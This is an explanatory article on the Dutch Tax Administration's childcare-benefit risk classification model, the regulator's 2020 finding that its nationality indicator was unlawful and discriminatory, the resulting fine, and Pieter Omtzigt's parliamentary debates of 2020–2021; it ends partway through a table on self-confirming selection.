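# Pieter Omtzigt on the Dutch Tax Administration's risk classification model and nationality profiling

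## How the benefits office selected applications for checks, 2013 to 2020

Pieter Omtzigt is a Dutch politician and trained econometrician. He entered the House of Representatives for the Christian Democrats in 2003, left the party in 2021, founded New Social Contract in 2023, and gave up his seat in April 2025. He became known for helping to expose the childcare benefits scandal, which he pursued for years with Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party.

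The Benefits Office (Toeslagen) was the part of the Dutch Tax Administration that granted, paid, checked and reclaimed benefits. In the years up to 2019, its staff treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes or missing papers, and demanded repayments that could run to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services (the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening) concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) that cabinet and parliament had failed, that the administration had acted unlawfully and that the courts had given people too little protection. One of the office's tools in those years was a risk classification model, which selected applications for staff to check. Until October 2018, the model used non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator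 in childcare benefit applications.

### Paid first, checked later

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare, with a larger share for those on lower incomes. About 583,000 households received it when the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The Benefits Office pays the benefit as an advance, within eight weeks of the application and usually before anyone has checked it. After the year ends, the office sets the final amount and reclaims any excess. A parent overpaid by €200 a month from January therefore owes €2,400 by December, perhaps without having noticed anything wrong.

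The office's director told the Data Protection Authority that the model was meant to catch such errors during the advance stage, before they grew into large debts. A computer system calculated a draft decision for every applicant, and once a month the office turned the drafts into formal decisions and payments. Just before it did so, staff ran the drafts through the model, which had separate versions for childcare benefit and housing benefit.

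Earlier checks had often relied on one criterion at a time. For example, the office had looked for children who did not live at the address of the parent claiming the benefit, but found that many of those parents were divorced and shared custody. Managers wanted a method that weighed many characteristics together, and on 16 April 2013 they approved a pilot with the consultancy Deloitte. Five days later a television programme reported that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. According to the parliamentary inquiry, officials then decided to speed up work on the model. They developed, tested and launched it over a holiday weekend, from 27 to 30 April, without a functional design or a privacy assessment.

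### What "self-learning" meant

The Tax Administration described the model as self-learning. Sander Koemans, a mathematician who managed Deloitte's team on the project from June 2013, explained the term under oath ten years later, in a hearing the inquiry published as *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023). The model used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical technique, in the software package SAS. Koemans did not regard it as artificial intelligence. He said the team had considered several methods and preferred this one because it would let staff find out afterwards why an application had scored high.

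Logistic regression starts from old cases with known outcomes, here applications that staff had labelled correct or incorrect. Each case has a value for every indicator, such as the distance between home and childcare. The software searches for the set of weights that best separates the two groups, and those weights then turn a new application into a number between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

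Each x is the application's value on one indicator, each b is that indicator's weight, and b₀ is a constant. The formula converts the weighted sum to a score between 0 (lowest risk) and 1 (highest).

Koemans testified that a joint team of Deloitte and Benefits Office analysts updated the model once a month. They added newly labelled cases to the old ones, estimated the weights again, tested the result and submitted it for approval. The model did not change by itself between runs. Benefits Office staff had proposed several dozen indicators, of which the regression typically kept ten to fifteen in a given month. The regression also set the cut-offs, such as whether a distance began to count at 10 or at 15 kilometres. When a member of the committee objected that feeding a model new cases hardly made it self-learning, Koemans called the question semantic.

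The office did not keep up the monthly retraining. In 2016 Deloitte noted in a presentation, which Koemans later gave to the inquiry, that the office was not retraining the model regularly, and he recalled a gap of several months. The eight scorecards that the regulator obtained are consistent with this. Four date from 2016, at three-month intervals, and the others from August 2017, May 2018, October 2018 and April 2019, though there may have been more in between.

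### Where the examples came from

A model of this kind can only reproduce the judgements in its examples, so it matters where they came from. The Ministry of Finance described their origin in two letters to parliament, both titled *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). In the letter of 26 November, the ministry wrote that most of the first examples were applications that staff had already checked by hand. Later examples included applications that the model itself had selected. In the letter of 8 December, the ministry added that in 2013 the builders had also taken cases from the predecessor of the fraud blacklist (FSV), the Tax Administration's register of fraud signals.

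This risks creating a feedback loop. If staff mostly check the kind of applicant they already suspect, they will mostly find errors there, and the next version of the model will select the same kind of applicant again. Random samples are the usual remedy, but the evidence on whether the office used them conflicts. A committee member told Koemans that, according to testimony at an earlier hearing, the office used none. Koemans replied that his team had supplied lists for random samples and had received labelled cases back, and the ministry also wrote that staff had assessed some randomly chosen applications over the years. The office therefore probably did use some random samples, but how many is unknown. The ministry gave the inquiry only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and no results of model runs, and the committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

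Koemans said that from mid-2013 reviewers agreed that 90 to 95 per cent of the selected cases were high-risk. This is a limited measure of quality, because much of the training material consisted of judgements by the same office and the figure does not cover errors among the applications that nobody looked at.

### Reading the scorecard

Training produced a scorecard, a table of indicators and the points each carried. The Data Protection Authority printed one row from the May 2018 scorecard, for the citizenship indicator, which recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch. Applicants with dual nationality counted as Dutch if either nationality was Dutch. Code 1 and missing or unknown values received 8 points, and code 0 received −1 point.

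There is no key to the codes, but official statements support only one reading, that applicants who were not Dutch got 8 points and those who were got −1. Code 1 therefore appears not to mean "Dutch". The regulator described the total of the points as the risk score, with the highest totals going to staff for checking, so more points meant more risk. The ministry likewise explained that a value contributed negatively when it predicted a correct application. Both the ministry and the office's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk. Applicants whose nationality was missing from the file scored as if they were not Dutch.

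Two parents submit applications that differ only in citizenship. Both pay a small share of the childcare fees themselves, which the ministry named as a strong indicator of error, and both use childcare more than 10 kilometres from home. The citizenship points below are real, but the other points are invented for this example.

| Indicator | Dutch parent | Parent who is not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Small own contribution (invented) | 30 | 30 |
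| Childcare over 10 km away (invented) | 15 | 15 |
| Citizenship indicator (May 2018) | −1 | 8 |
| Total | 44 | 53 |

The gap is 9 points whatever the other rows contain, but its effect on the risk score depends on how many points the parent already has. If, again for illustration, every 20 points double the odds of an error and 44 points correspond to a risk score of 0.77, the second parent scores 0.82. A Dutch applicant with a score of 0.05, the average according to the ministry, would have scored only about 0.07 without Dutch citizenship. The director could therefore truthfully tell the regulator that not being Dutch was never enough on its own for a high score. It could still lead to one when other indicators had already brought the applicant close.

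The ministry argued in its December letter that nobody could state the effect of a single indicator on the risk score over time, because the indicators worked in combination and removing one would shift the weights of the rest. This is true of how the model would have behaved if it had never been offered nationality, but the points for each indicator can be read directly from a given month's scorecard.

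### Who ended up on the list

The Data Protection Authority received two accounts of the selection rule and reported both without choosing between them. Benefits Office staff said that the 100 applications with the highest risk scores went to reviewers. The office had written that reviewers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring applications below that threshold. The two rules select the same applications only in a month when no more than 100 score above 0.8.

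Other evidence suggests that staffing limited how many applications were selected. Koemans remembered monthly lists of 100 to 150 cases per benefit, occasionally 300, depending on how many the reviewers could handle. The ministry also wrote that the number depended on capacity. A list of 150 cases equals about one in 3,900 of the households receiving childcare benefit in 2020. More than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2, so the listed cases came from the small share with the highest scores.

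A high score did not always lead to a check. The team kept only new applications and changes that would raise the benefit. According to the ministry, the office also skipped cases with a pending objection and cases that staff had checked recently.

### What selection could lead to

An employee, not the model, compared the application with the legal requirements and decided whether the applicant had a right to benefit. The employee saw neither the risk score nor the indicators behind it. This may have kept the score from influencing the decision, but it also meant that the employee had no particular error to look for and could not tell the parent what had prompted the check.

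The ministry wrote that during a check, new applicants could go without payment for one month and sometimes several, which could cause them financial difficulty. Parents who already received the benefit kept the old amount, but any increase they had requested was on hold. Reviewers often requested documents, such as proof of working hours or of the parents' own contribution. If the documents did not arrive or the office failed to record them properly, staff could wrongly cut the benefit.

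The heaviest losses came from the rules that staff applied at this point. Until October 2019 the office interpreted the law so strictly that one missing piece of information, or a small unpaid part of the parents' contribution, could invalidate the whole application. Staff then stopped the benefit and reclaimed what the office had already paid. If officials also concluded that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused a payment plan based on what the parent could afford. These rules applied no matter how a case had been selected for review, but the ministry acknowledged that the model made some parents more likely to face them.

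### The group investigations and the blacklist

From 2013, a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) investigated people and firms it suspected of organising fraud, often childcare agencies. The office could then check the parents who used such an agency as a group, whatever their individual scores, and many parents came under suspicion this way. Staff also entered names by hand on a separate fraud blacklist. About half of the people on it also went onto a supervision list, and for a long time every new application or change they made went to a reviewer.

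The model was not fully separate from the supervision list or the CAF investigations. It was trained partly on the results of checks on people from the supervision list. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the CAF investigations had not used the model, although the regulator's report of July 2020 had already quoted the Tax Administration as saying that CAF used the risk scores to see whether a fraud signal involved many high-risk applications. The ministry corrected its statement in April 2022, saying that a screening team involved in launching the investigations had received the scores. On the available evidence, the scores added information to existing suspicions and were not used to choose whom to investigate.

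### Shutdown

The Benefits Office stopped using the model in November 2019 because management moved the reviewers to a growing number of objections and complaints. The office's management team formally withdrew the model in July 2020, the same month the regulator found the use of the citizenship indicator unlawful and discriminatory. The team did so because the office had not adequately described the privacy risks, or the measures against them, in an impact assessment, as the European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, required. Koemans recalled that an outside party had interviewed him for such an assessment in the spring of 2014, but he never saw the result. Management did not adopt one until March 2021.

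## The questions about nationality and the regulator's finding of July 2020

### The denial of July 2017

In April 2017 the Data Protection Authority received a tip that Benefits Office staff kept Excel files listing the second nationality of Dutch parents who applied for childcare benefit. The tipster also suspected that the office used nationality to select people for checks, and that it checked applicants with a foreign nationality more often than those with only Dutch nationality. A similar tip followed in July.

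The Tax Administration's director-general answered the regulator's questions on 18 July 2017. He said the office had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality as a criterion for extra checks on "these applicants". The first statement was false. Whether the second was true depends on whom he meant by "these applicants". If he meant Dutch parents with a second nationality, it was correct for the risk classification model, which counted them as Dutch. If he meant all applicants, it was wrong, because the model was then adding risk points for applicants who were not Dutch.

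The correction took 21 months. In February 2018 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, opened an inquiry into the office's risk profiles, and the Tax Administration provided documents for it. The Data Protection Authority requested the same documents and learned from them that second nationalities were still in the office's payment system. On 25 April 2019 its inspectors visited the office in Utrecht. The director told them that the 2017 statements had been incorrect or not entirely complete, and the inspectors found a record that listed one person as both Dutch and Turkish.

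Before the visit, the regulator's inquiry had concentrated on second nationality. The regulator then widened it to every use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality, so it also covered the citizenship indicator.

The matter became public through press reports in May 2019, and much of the coverage that followed was about whether the Tax Administration had engaged in ethnic profiling. On 11 June, state secretary Menno Snel informed parliament of the incorrect statement. By then, Omtzigt and Leijten were pressing the ministry over the wider scandal, but the regulator's inquiry had started with a tip, not a question in parliament. Neither the regulator's report nor the government's reply to it names Omtzigt, so they are not evidence of what he asked or said about second nationality before July 2020.

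### What the regulator found

The regulator completed its report on 16 July 2020 and published it the next day. It judged three practices separately.

| Practice | Period | Did a Dutch citizen's second nationality matter? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the dual nationality of Dutch citizens | January 2014 to June 2020 | Yes | Unlawful |
| Citizenship indicator in the model | At least March 2016 to October 2018 | No | Unlawful and discriminatory |
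| Nationality searches in organised fraud cases | 2013 to 2019 | Yes | Unlawful and discriminatory |

The storage problem began with a change in the population register. Until January 2014 the register recorded both nationalities of Dutch citizens who had two, and the Benefits Office copied them. The new register recorded only their Dutch nationality, but the office kept its old copies. On 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, its payment system held two nationalities for 1.4 million people. The Tax Administration could not work out how many of them were Dutch parents who had applied for childcare benefit. By January 2020 the system still held a second nationality for 110,000 people, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

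A public body may process personal data if it needs them for its public task. The Data Protection Authority accepted that the office needed to know an applicant's nationality, because a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, and the grounds for lawful residence differ by nationality. A Dutch citizen already meets this condition, so a second nationality cannot affect the outcome. Storing it was therefore unlawful, though the regulator did not call the storage discriminatory.

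The regulator concluded that the citizenship indicator did not meet the same requirement of necessity, because the office could have used a less intrusive indicator. This conclusion was also the main basis for its finding of discrimination.

### Nationality in fraud investigations

The third practice took several forms. On 9 July 2013, less than three months after the television report on the Bulgarian fraud, the office ordered a monthly list of the nationalities of everyone involved in a benefit application. Staff wanted to see whether applications from one nationality were suddenly rising. According to the Tax Administration, a rise alone had no consequences, but it could lead to an investigation if login details or citizen service numbers from earlier fraud cases also appeared.

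It is unknown how often staff received these lists, because the employee responsible had deleted the queries, citing privacy law. One overview, for 2014, survived in an employee's own files. In an email from that period, an employee announced a list of applications "by ethnicity", to compare with the previous year's and see whether anything looked odd. The Tax Administration told the Data Protection Authority that the writer had meant nationality.

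Staff also looked up nationality when they received a fraud signal, for example about a childcare agency. They requested data on the parents involved, including both nationalities, and from 2014 they summarised the nationalities in a table. They theorised that a homogeneous group could point to organised fraud. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 the office ran 213 such queries, all of which returned nationality because the standard template included it. The regulator found nothing in them to support the theory, and no evidence that the information had ever helped a fraud investigation. The Tax Administration conceded that it had gone too far.

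In two cases from 2014, the office went beyond the people named in a signal and searched for everyone of one nationality.

The first began with income tax returns. Tax officials had noticed returns for up to 40 people a day coming from one internet address, which they traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam Zuidoost. Nearly all of these returns, for 120 to 150 people in total, claimed incorrect deductions for donations. The officials suspected that someone was exploiting the Ghanaians, not that the Ghanaians had organised the fraud. In January 2014 the Benefits Office nevertheless searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The result included 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit, according to the regulator's report. (Its later fine decision has 6,074, probably a transposition.)

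The Data Protection Authority could not establish why a signal about at most 150 people had led to a search of thousands. In its own analysis, the office found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and considered a link with the neighbourhood more likely. The Tax Administration said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the regulator could not verify this.

The second search followed a tip from the fiscal investigation service that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. In February 2014 the office requested data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in June or the second half of 2013. An evaluation that the Tax Administration handed over in June 2020 described 246 of these applicants as risky and recorded a decision to send them letters about their applications.

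The regulator judged these two searches most harshly. Because each singled out one nationality, it applied a standard from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights under which only "very weighty reasons" could justify them. It found no such reasons and called the processing extremely improper.

### Dual nationality was never an indicator in the model

The Data Protection Authority stated that the model did not use dual nationality as an indicator. It based this on the scorecards and training results, which go back to March 2016. For earlier years, the only evidence is the Tax Administration's statement that neither the model nor its predecessors ever used dual nationality. The Tax Administration also said that the citizenship indicator had been in the model since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016.

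The regulator's fine decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), explains that the Ghanaian and Bulgarian fraud searches could also return people who had Dutch nationality. A parent with both Dutch and Ghanaian nationality got the favourable Dutch score in the model, but could still appear in the search of January 2014 because of the Ghanaian nationality.

This helps explain how accounts of the affair came to merge the two. The first tip already combined files on second nationality with a suspicion about selection. The Benefits Office then told the Ombudsman that a second nationality was not a reason for selection. That was correct for the model, but it did not answer whether citizenship was a reason.

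The government also blurred the distinction. In its letter to parliament of 17 July 2020, the Ministry of Finance correctly explained that the model treated Dutch citizens with dual nationality as Dutch. Later in the letter, it wrote that people with a non-Dutch nationality, whether or not they were also Dutch, were more likely to get a manual check than people with only Dutch nationality. That sentence referred to the unlawful practices as a group. It is defensible for the fraud searches but wrong for the model, and anyone who read only that sentence would easily conclude that the algorithm had penalised dual nationals.

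### The discrimination test

European privacy law requires personal data processing to be fair as well as lawful. The Data Protection Authority reasoned that processing cannot be fair if it violates the ban on discrimination in the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties. It therefore applied a test with four conditions, all of which had to be met.

1. **Comparable cases.** The regulator compared Dutch applicants, with or without a second nationality, with applicants who were not Dutch. It considered them very similar, because they had applied for the same benefit and differed only in citizenship.
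2. **Distinction.** The model treated the two groups differently, since not being Dutch contributed to the risk score.
3. **Disadvantage.** A higher score meant a greater chance of a manual check. The regulator did not calculate how much greater, or examine whether any parent had lost money as a result.
4. **No objective justification.** The office had to prove that the distinction was reasonable and proportionate to its aim of finding incorrect applications. The regulator concluded that it had failed to do so.

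The last condition was decisive. Parents who are not Dutch can still have a right to childcare benefit. Citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland qualify on this point if they are registered in a Dutch municipality, and most other foreigners qualify if they have a valid residence permit. The indicator put all of them in the same category as people without lawful residence.

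The regulator proposed an alternative indicator of whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or another nationality with a valid residence permit. Under the May 2018 scorecard, a French mother registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian father with a valid permit would each have received 8 points, and a Dutch parent −1. The proposed indicator would have put all three in the same category.

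This argument is convincing if the purpose of the indicator was to find people without a right to reside. But the model was used to find incorrect applications in general, including those with the wrong number of childcare hours, and the alternative would not help with these. The office could have argued that citizenship predicted such errors too. The regulator did not examine how well the indicator predicted anything, and did not have to, because the burden of proof was on the office. The minister later acknowledged that the indicator had lacked an objective basis. The ministry traced it only to what staff had found in earlier checks, which is weak evidence if staff had already been checking foreigners more often.

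The regulator's choice of standard is also debatable. It cited case law under which any difference in treatment based on nationality requires very weighty reasons, but applied that standard only to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches. For the model, it required a reasonable and objective justification. The indicator failed this milder test, so it would have failed the stricter one too.

When the office retrained the model in 2018, citizenship no longer helped to predict which applications were incorrect. The indicator disappeared from the scorecard by October for that reason, not because of legal objections. The Tax Administration attributed citizenship's loss of predictive value to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced the number of errors. That explains the overall drop in errors, but not why citizenship stopped predicting them. According to the ministry,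 the office removed the indicator from the model altogether in April 2019, the month of the inspectors' visit.

### Why the ban on automated decisions did not apply

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Data Protection Authority classified the model as profiling because the model automatically assessed individual applicants from their personal data. But the regulator did not test the model against Article 22, because an employee made the decision on the benefit.

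Ordinary awards, by contrast, were fully automated, and the regulator approved of this. Dutch law allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a public task and do not rely on profiling. The computer applied the legal conditions to each applicant's circumstances, and parents could object to the result.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the model, rather than an employee, selected which applications to review, and selection alone could delay a payment. The regulator looked at who decided on the benefit but did not discuss whether the selection was itself a decision with significant effects.

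### Why the regulator did not find racial discrimination

Privacy law gives special protection to data that reveal race or ethnic origin, and in principle forbids processing them. The Data Protection Authority held that nationality alone does not reveal either, because it is a legal status that people can acquire, lose or give up. Nationality can reveal race or ethnic origin when combined with other data, such as country of birth. It also counts as specially protected data if an organisation uses it to distinguish by ethnicity, or could reasonably foresee that its use would do so.

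The regulator found no sign of any of this. The Tax Administration received people's place and country of birth, but used them only for inheritance tax. The model did not combine citizenship with other data that indicated ethnic origin, and in the fraud cases staff had used nationality to see how homogeneous a group was. The regulator concluded that racial discrimination had not been sufficiently shown.

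The regulator discussed foreseeability briefly. It stated that the office could not have foreseen a distinction by ethnicity, but gave no figures on who had received the higher scores. People without Dutch nationality differ in ethnic background from the population as a whole, so an indicator that disadvantages them will affect some ethnic groups more than others.

In an annex, the regulator added that the office could not have engaged in ethnic profiling in the privacy-law sense, because the office did not have the necessary data on race or ethnicity. It noted that in public debate people often use the term simply to mean discrimination, which the regulator had found. The Ministry of Finance told parliament that, according to the regulator, there had been no ethnic profiling or racial discrimination. On racial discrimination, this went further than the report, which had found no proof of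 it but had not ruled it out.

### The government's response and the fine

State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen responded on 17 July 2020, the day the report came out. In her letter for the Ministry of Finance, she called the findings very serious and apologized. She wrote that the ministry did not know how the practices had affected individual parents. She also reported that the office had only recently discovered an old query containing nationality that was still running, and that a further search had found three more. The ministry had already filed a criminal complaint in May over suspicions that included discrimination by officials, and she left it to the public prosecutor to decide whether the conduct was a crime.

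The regulator set the fine on 25 November 2021 and announced it on 7 December. The total of €2.75 million covered all three violations:

- €750,000 for storing the dual nationality of Dutch citizens
- €1 million for the citizenship indicator
- €1 million for using nationality in organised fraud investigations

Only part of the fine was therefore for the algorithm. The Data Protection Authority started from a standard fine of €525,000 per violation and raised each to €750,000, the maximum in that category. It considered this too low for the two discriminatory practices and raised those fines to the maximum of the next category. It counted only the period from 1 January 2016, when it gained the power to fine these violations, so the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches of 2014 were not included.

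The regulator's reasons for the high amounts included parents' dependence on the benefit, the long duration of the violations, and the false statements of July 2017, which had misled the regulator and delayed the investigation. It also held against the ministry that the regulator's predecessor had already advised against recording unnecessary dual nationalities in 2012. It estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million. This estimate includes everyone whose second nationality was in the files, whether or not the model disadvantaged them.

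Van Huffelen apologised again on the day of the announcement. In her letter for the Ministry of Finance, she called the fine very painful and wrote that she would not contest it.

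## Omtzigt's case in parliament after the finding, 2020 to 2021

### The Christian Democrats' questions of September 2020

State secretary Van Huffelen wrote on 18 August 2020, in reply to written questions from Omtzigt, that the Benefits Office had given the regulator a false picture in July 2017, but she could not conclude it had done so knowingly. Omtzigt's party, the Christian Democrats, did not accept this. On 24 September the party groups in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) submitted questions about the regulator's report. These appear in the House's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), which attributes the Christian Democrats' questions to the group and does not name Omtzigt.

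The group maintained that the office had misled the regulator on purpose. Both tips, it wrote, came from owners of childcare businesses whose clients had lost their benefit. One of these owners ran the childminding agency in the CAF 11 case, the group investigation where the scandal began, and officials had discussed lists showing parents' second nationality with that owner. The office was also fighting the parents in court at the time, and the group suspected that officials feared an admission would damage their case. The group pressed the point because accidental errors call for better records, whereas deliberate ones call for different supervision and a change of culture.

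This circumstantial evidence suggests that some officials knew of the lists and had a motive to hide them, but not that whoever drafted the July 2017 reply was among them. In her answers of 17 November 2020, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), Van Huffelen repeated that she had no indication of intent. She also disclosed that the data protection officer had investigated a complaint against the Benefits Office about second nationality by questioning the office itself, and had relied on its answers in telling the complainant that there were no irregularities.

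The group thought the model's use of nationality was also wrong, but "much less deliberate" than the storage of second nationalities. It noted that the model counted dual nationals as Dutch, and that nationality was less visible to staff as one factor inside a model than as an entry in a file. Van Huffelen's answers weaken that view, because they show that staff chose the citizenship indicator deliberately. She wrote that the office had added it because of the Bulgarian fraud and the risk of errors in foreign students' applications for housing benefit. Neither reason had much to do with ordinary parents applying for childcare benefit.

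The group also asked how the violations were connected. The July 2017 tip concerned a childcare provider outside the CAF investigations. The office had reportedly stopped benefits for the provider's clients of foreign origin but not for its Dutch clients. The group wondered whether the model had selected the clients of foreign origin, and did not understand how that was consistent with the model's treatment of dual nationals. Van Huffelen replied that the office had looked into the tip and had stopped benefits for parents of both backgrounds, but in that answer she did not address the model's possible role. The finance committee complained that the answers were incomplete, and she sent a supplementary reply on 18 January 2021.

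### The debate of 1 February 2021

The committee debated the answers two weeks later, together with several letters on blacklists, privacy and income tax. The transcript is the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021). Omtzigt spoke for the Christian Democrats. Van Huffelen answered for benefits and customs, and her colleague Hans Vijlbrief for the Tax Administration.

Omtzigt mainly complained that the Tax Administration did not obey the law. He said it had broken general administrative law, withheld documents from judges, stopped benefits unlawfully and misapplied tax rules, and that, according to the ministry's latest letters, it had also broken the privacy law and the Archives Act. He remarked that it sometimes seemed easier to ask which laws it did obey. The Tax Administration did not expect to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation until 2024.

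Omtzigt then said that the fraud blacklist had contained about 300,000 people and that roughly 5,000 officials, later 1,000, had been able to consult it. When parliament asked whether there were other blacklists, the ministry had said no, but it had since found 211 lists. By his count, 21 contained risk signals, 15 suspicions of fraud and 23 nationality, while 148 still needed examination. (These figures add up to 207, not 211.) Customs had also kept records of 1.17 million Dutch citizens with dual nationality.

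Vijlbrief conceded that the earlier answer about blacklists had been wrong, but he doubted that every local notepad among the 211 counted as one. Van Huffelen explained that Customs had been using a leftover copy of an old register. Staff had discovered this in October 2020 but had not told her immediately. Another local copy had been found the week before the debate, and on 28 January Customs had switched off the application that used it. She said that Customs did not appear to have used the information in decisions, but that the ministry would investigate further.

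All of this concerned lists, records and fraud policy. Omtzigt did not mention the risk classification model in the debate, and his figures do not show which parents it selected. Van Huffelen discussed the regulator's findings on selection, but again described them imprecisely. She told the committee that the office had checked people with dual nationality more often, although her written answers of November had stated that second nationality played no role in the model. She also said that by the time the indicator was removed in 2018, it was already clear that the office was not allowed to use it, but the regulator had found only a statistical reason for the removal. She promised Farid Azarkan of the party Denk more details.

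Omtzigt came closest to discussing automated selection when he raised project code 1043, which the Tax Administration attached to income tax returns it wanted to examine more closely. He did not object to the original idea of extra checks on people with the highest deductions, but seriously ill people with high care costs had to prove those costs again every year. He also noted that since 2018, corrections to returns handled under the code had run at nearly twice the average. He asked whether these returns really contained so many more errors or whether officials simply rejected everything.

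### From unlawful files to untrustworthy selection

Omtzigt's complaints imply an argument about risk selection that he did not spell out. An agency that selects citizens for checks must be able to show that it is allowed to use the data and that the data are correct. The Tax Administration had broken the laws that govern its data and could not say with certainty what it held, so parliament had no good reason to trust its selections.

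In later exchanges, Omtzigt asked how many of the 300,000 people on the blacklist had been labelled as fraudsters by officials. He said the Tax Administration could run queries on anything, even when it was not allowed to, so it could run one for parliament. Vijlbrief promised to return to the question later in the debate, but gave no number.

Omtzigt also wanted to know who had received the data. Vijlbrief said there had been no structural sharing. Omtzigt objected to the word "structural" and cited a privacy assessment, released the week before, that named the employee insurance agency UWV and a regional partnership against organised crime among the recipients. A person whom officials had wrongly recorded as a fraudster could therefore still appear as one in another agency's files, and a letter to that person would not remove the entry. Vijlbrief agreed to alert the partner organisations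 and report back to the House.

Bart Snels of GreenLeft extended the issue to algorithms. He asked Vijlbrief whether he could rule out that discriminatory algorithms were still used in fraud policy. Vijlbrief could not rule it out because he did not know.

Omtzigt's argument is strong, since the state secretaries conceded most of the facts. But it concerns the agency's conduct rather than any particular selection criterion, so it counts equally against a model that never used nationality. It would be much weaker once the agency had put its files in order, and it does not settle whether a law-abiding agency could use nationality.

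Omtzigt still wanted the Tax Administration to look for fraud. He said the blacklist had become unusable but genuine fraud signals still existed, and he asked whether there was now a lawful system for recording the serious ones. Without one, he warned, the House might be complaining in two years' time that the agency had missed fraud, and policy would swing back. Van Huffelen had acknowledged in November that switching off systems made supervision less effective and could hamper criminal investigations. Vijlbrief replied to Omtzigt that the Tax Administration was building a temporary replacement with better safeguards.

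### The motions

In the second round, Omtzigt said he was disappointed and wondered what the ministry had done in the year since it shut down the blacklist. He asked in a motion for a list, within two weeks, of every law the Tax Administration had failed to follow in the past seven years.

Steven van Weyenberg of D66 asked whether Omtzigt meant each individual breach. Omtzigt said he meant cases in which instructions or policy had set a law aside for months or years, such as people waiting eighteen months for a decision due within six weeks. Vijlbrief left the motion to the judgement of the House but would not promise to meet the deadline. Omtzigt replied that a state secretary who did not have this in order was not in control of the Tax Administration. He had been asking about compliance with privacy law since 2017, and the ministry had always told him that it was almost compliant. Now Vijlbrief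 was saying that staff had to work through 900 applications. Omtzigt asked whether the 2018 action plan had been fictitious.

He also co-signed a motion by Snels that asked the government to establish how many people the blacklist had wrongly harmed and to work out possible compensation. In the motion most relevant to the model, Azarkan and Van Weyenberg called for an immediate ban on any direct or indirect use of nationality or ethnicity in risk profiling for law enforcement. Omtzigt did not co-sponsor it, but that does not show that he opposed it.

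### The case for using nationality

Léon de Jong of the Freedom Party (PVV) argued that the government was about to discard a useful tool. He condemned the Benefits Office for punishing parents' small mistakes as fraud and giving them no chance to defend themselves, but he did not think recording nationality had caused this.

Under his proposal, the population register would again record every nationality a person held, but agencies would not use the information at first. They could use it for targeted checks, as one indicator among several, only if they could show objectively that fraud was unusually common within one nationality. De Jong compared this to examining a junction where many accidents happen. He said that a check did not accuse the whole group, and that money lost to fraudsters was no longer available to honest people. He added that the information could also help to find people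 whom fraudsters had exploited.

The strongest reason for such a rule is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose they can check 100 applications, and sound evidence puts the error rate at 10 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in another. They will find about ten errors if they check only the first group, and about five if they check only the second. An agency that ignores the difference will find fewer errors with the same staff.

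Azarkan objected that the office had already combined nationality with other variables, as De Jong was proposing. De Jong answered that the office had treated not being Dutch as a standard sign of fraud, whereas he would require proof first. He made the same distinction about the search of all Ghanaian applicants, which had started from a signal about a small group.

But the model came close to meeting De Jong's condition, since the weight it gave citizenship came from the results of earlier checks. If those results count as objective proof, his rule would have allowed the indicator that the regulator had found discriminatory. Otherwise, his proposal depends on a better way of measuring fraud, which he did not describe.

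Leijten disputed that nationality was useful at all. She said the Bulgarian fraud got its name because organised criminals in Rotterdam had happened to use Bulgarians, and that they could equally have recruited in a Polish village. She argued that investigators who concentrated on one group would let others escape. Van Huffelen also said that nationality had been of no use in investigations, and that the law did not allow its use for this purpose anyway. Her claim about usefulness went further than her evidence, because she had written in November that it was no longer possible to establish how far nationality had helped to detect fraud before 2014. Snels argued that the government should reject selection by nationality even if it worked.

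### Unequal chances and self-confirming selection

Van Weyenberg objected that two people who commit the same offence should have the same chance of being caught. Under De Jong's proposal, a person's chance would depend on what others with the same nationality had done. This objection holds even if the group's fraud rate is higher.

Henk Nijboer of the Labour Party asked De Jong to imagine green and purple drivers, with the police stopping the purple ones every day because they supposedly belonged to a higher-risk group, even though they had done nothing wrong and their papers were always in order. De Jong replied that such checks would be justified if there were evidence of a substantial problem, but wrong otherwise. For benefit applicants, a check also delayed payment.

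Others questioned whether the evidence could be trusted. Gerrit-Jan van Otterloo of the pensioners' party 50PLUS, citing the regulator, pointed out that a group which officials check often will appear more often in their reports, even if its members are no more likely to commit fraud. Consider two groups that make equally many errors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
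| Applications with errors (5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Applications checked | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Errors found, on average | 10 | 5 |
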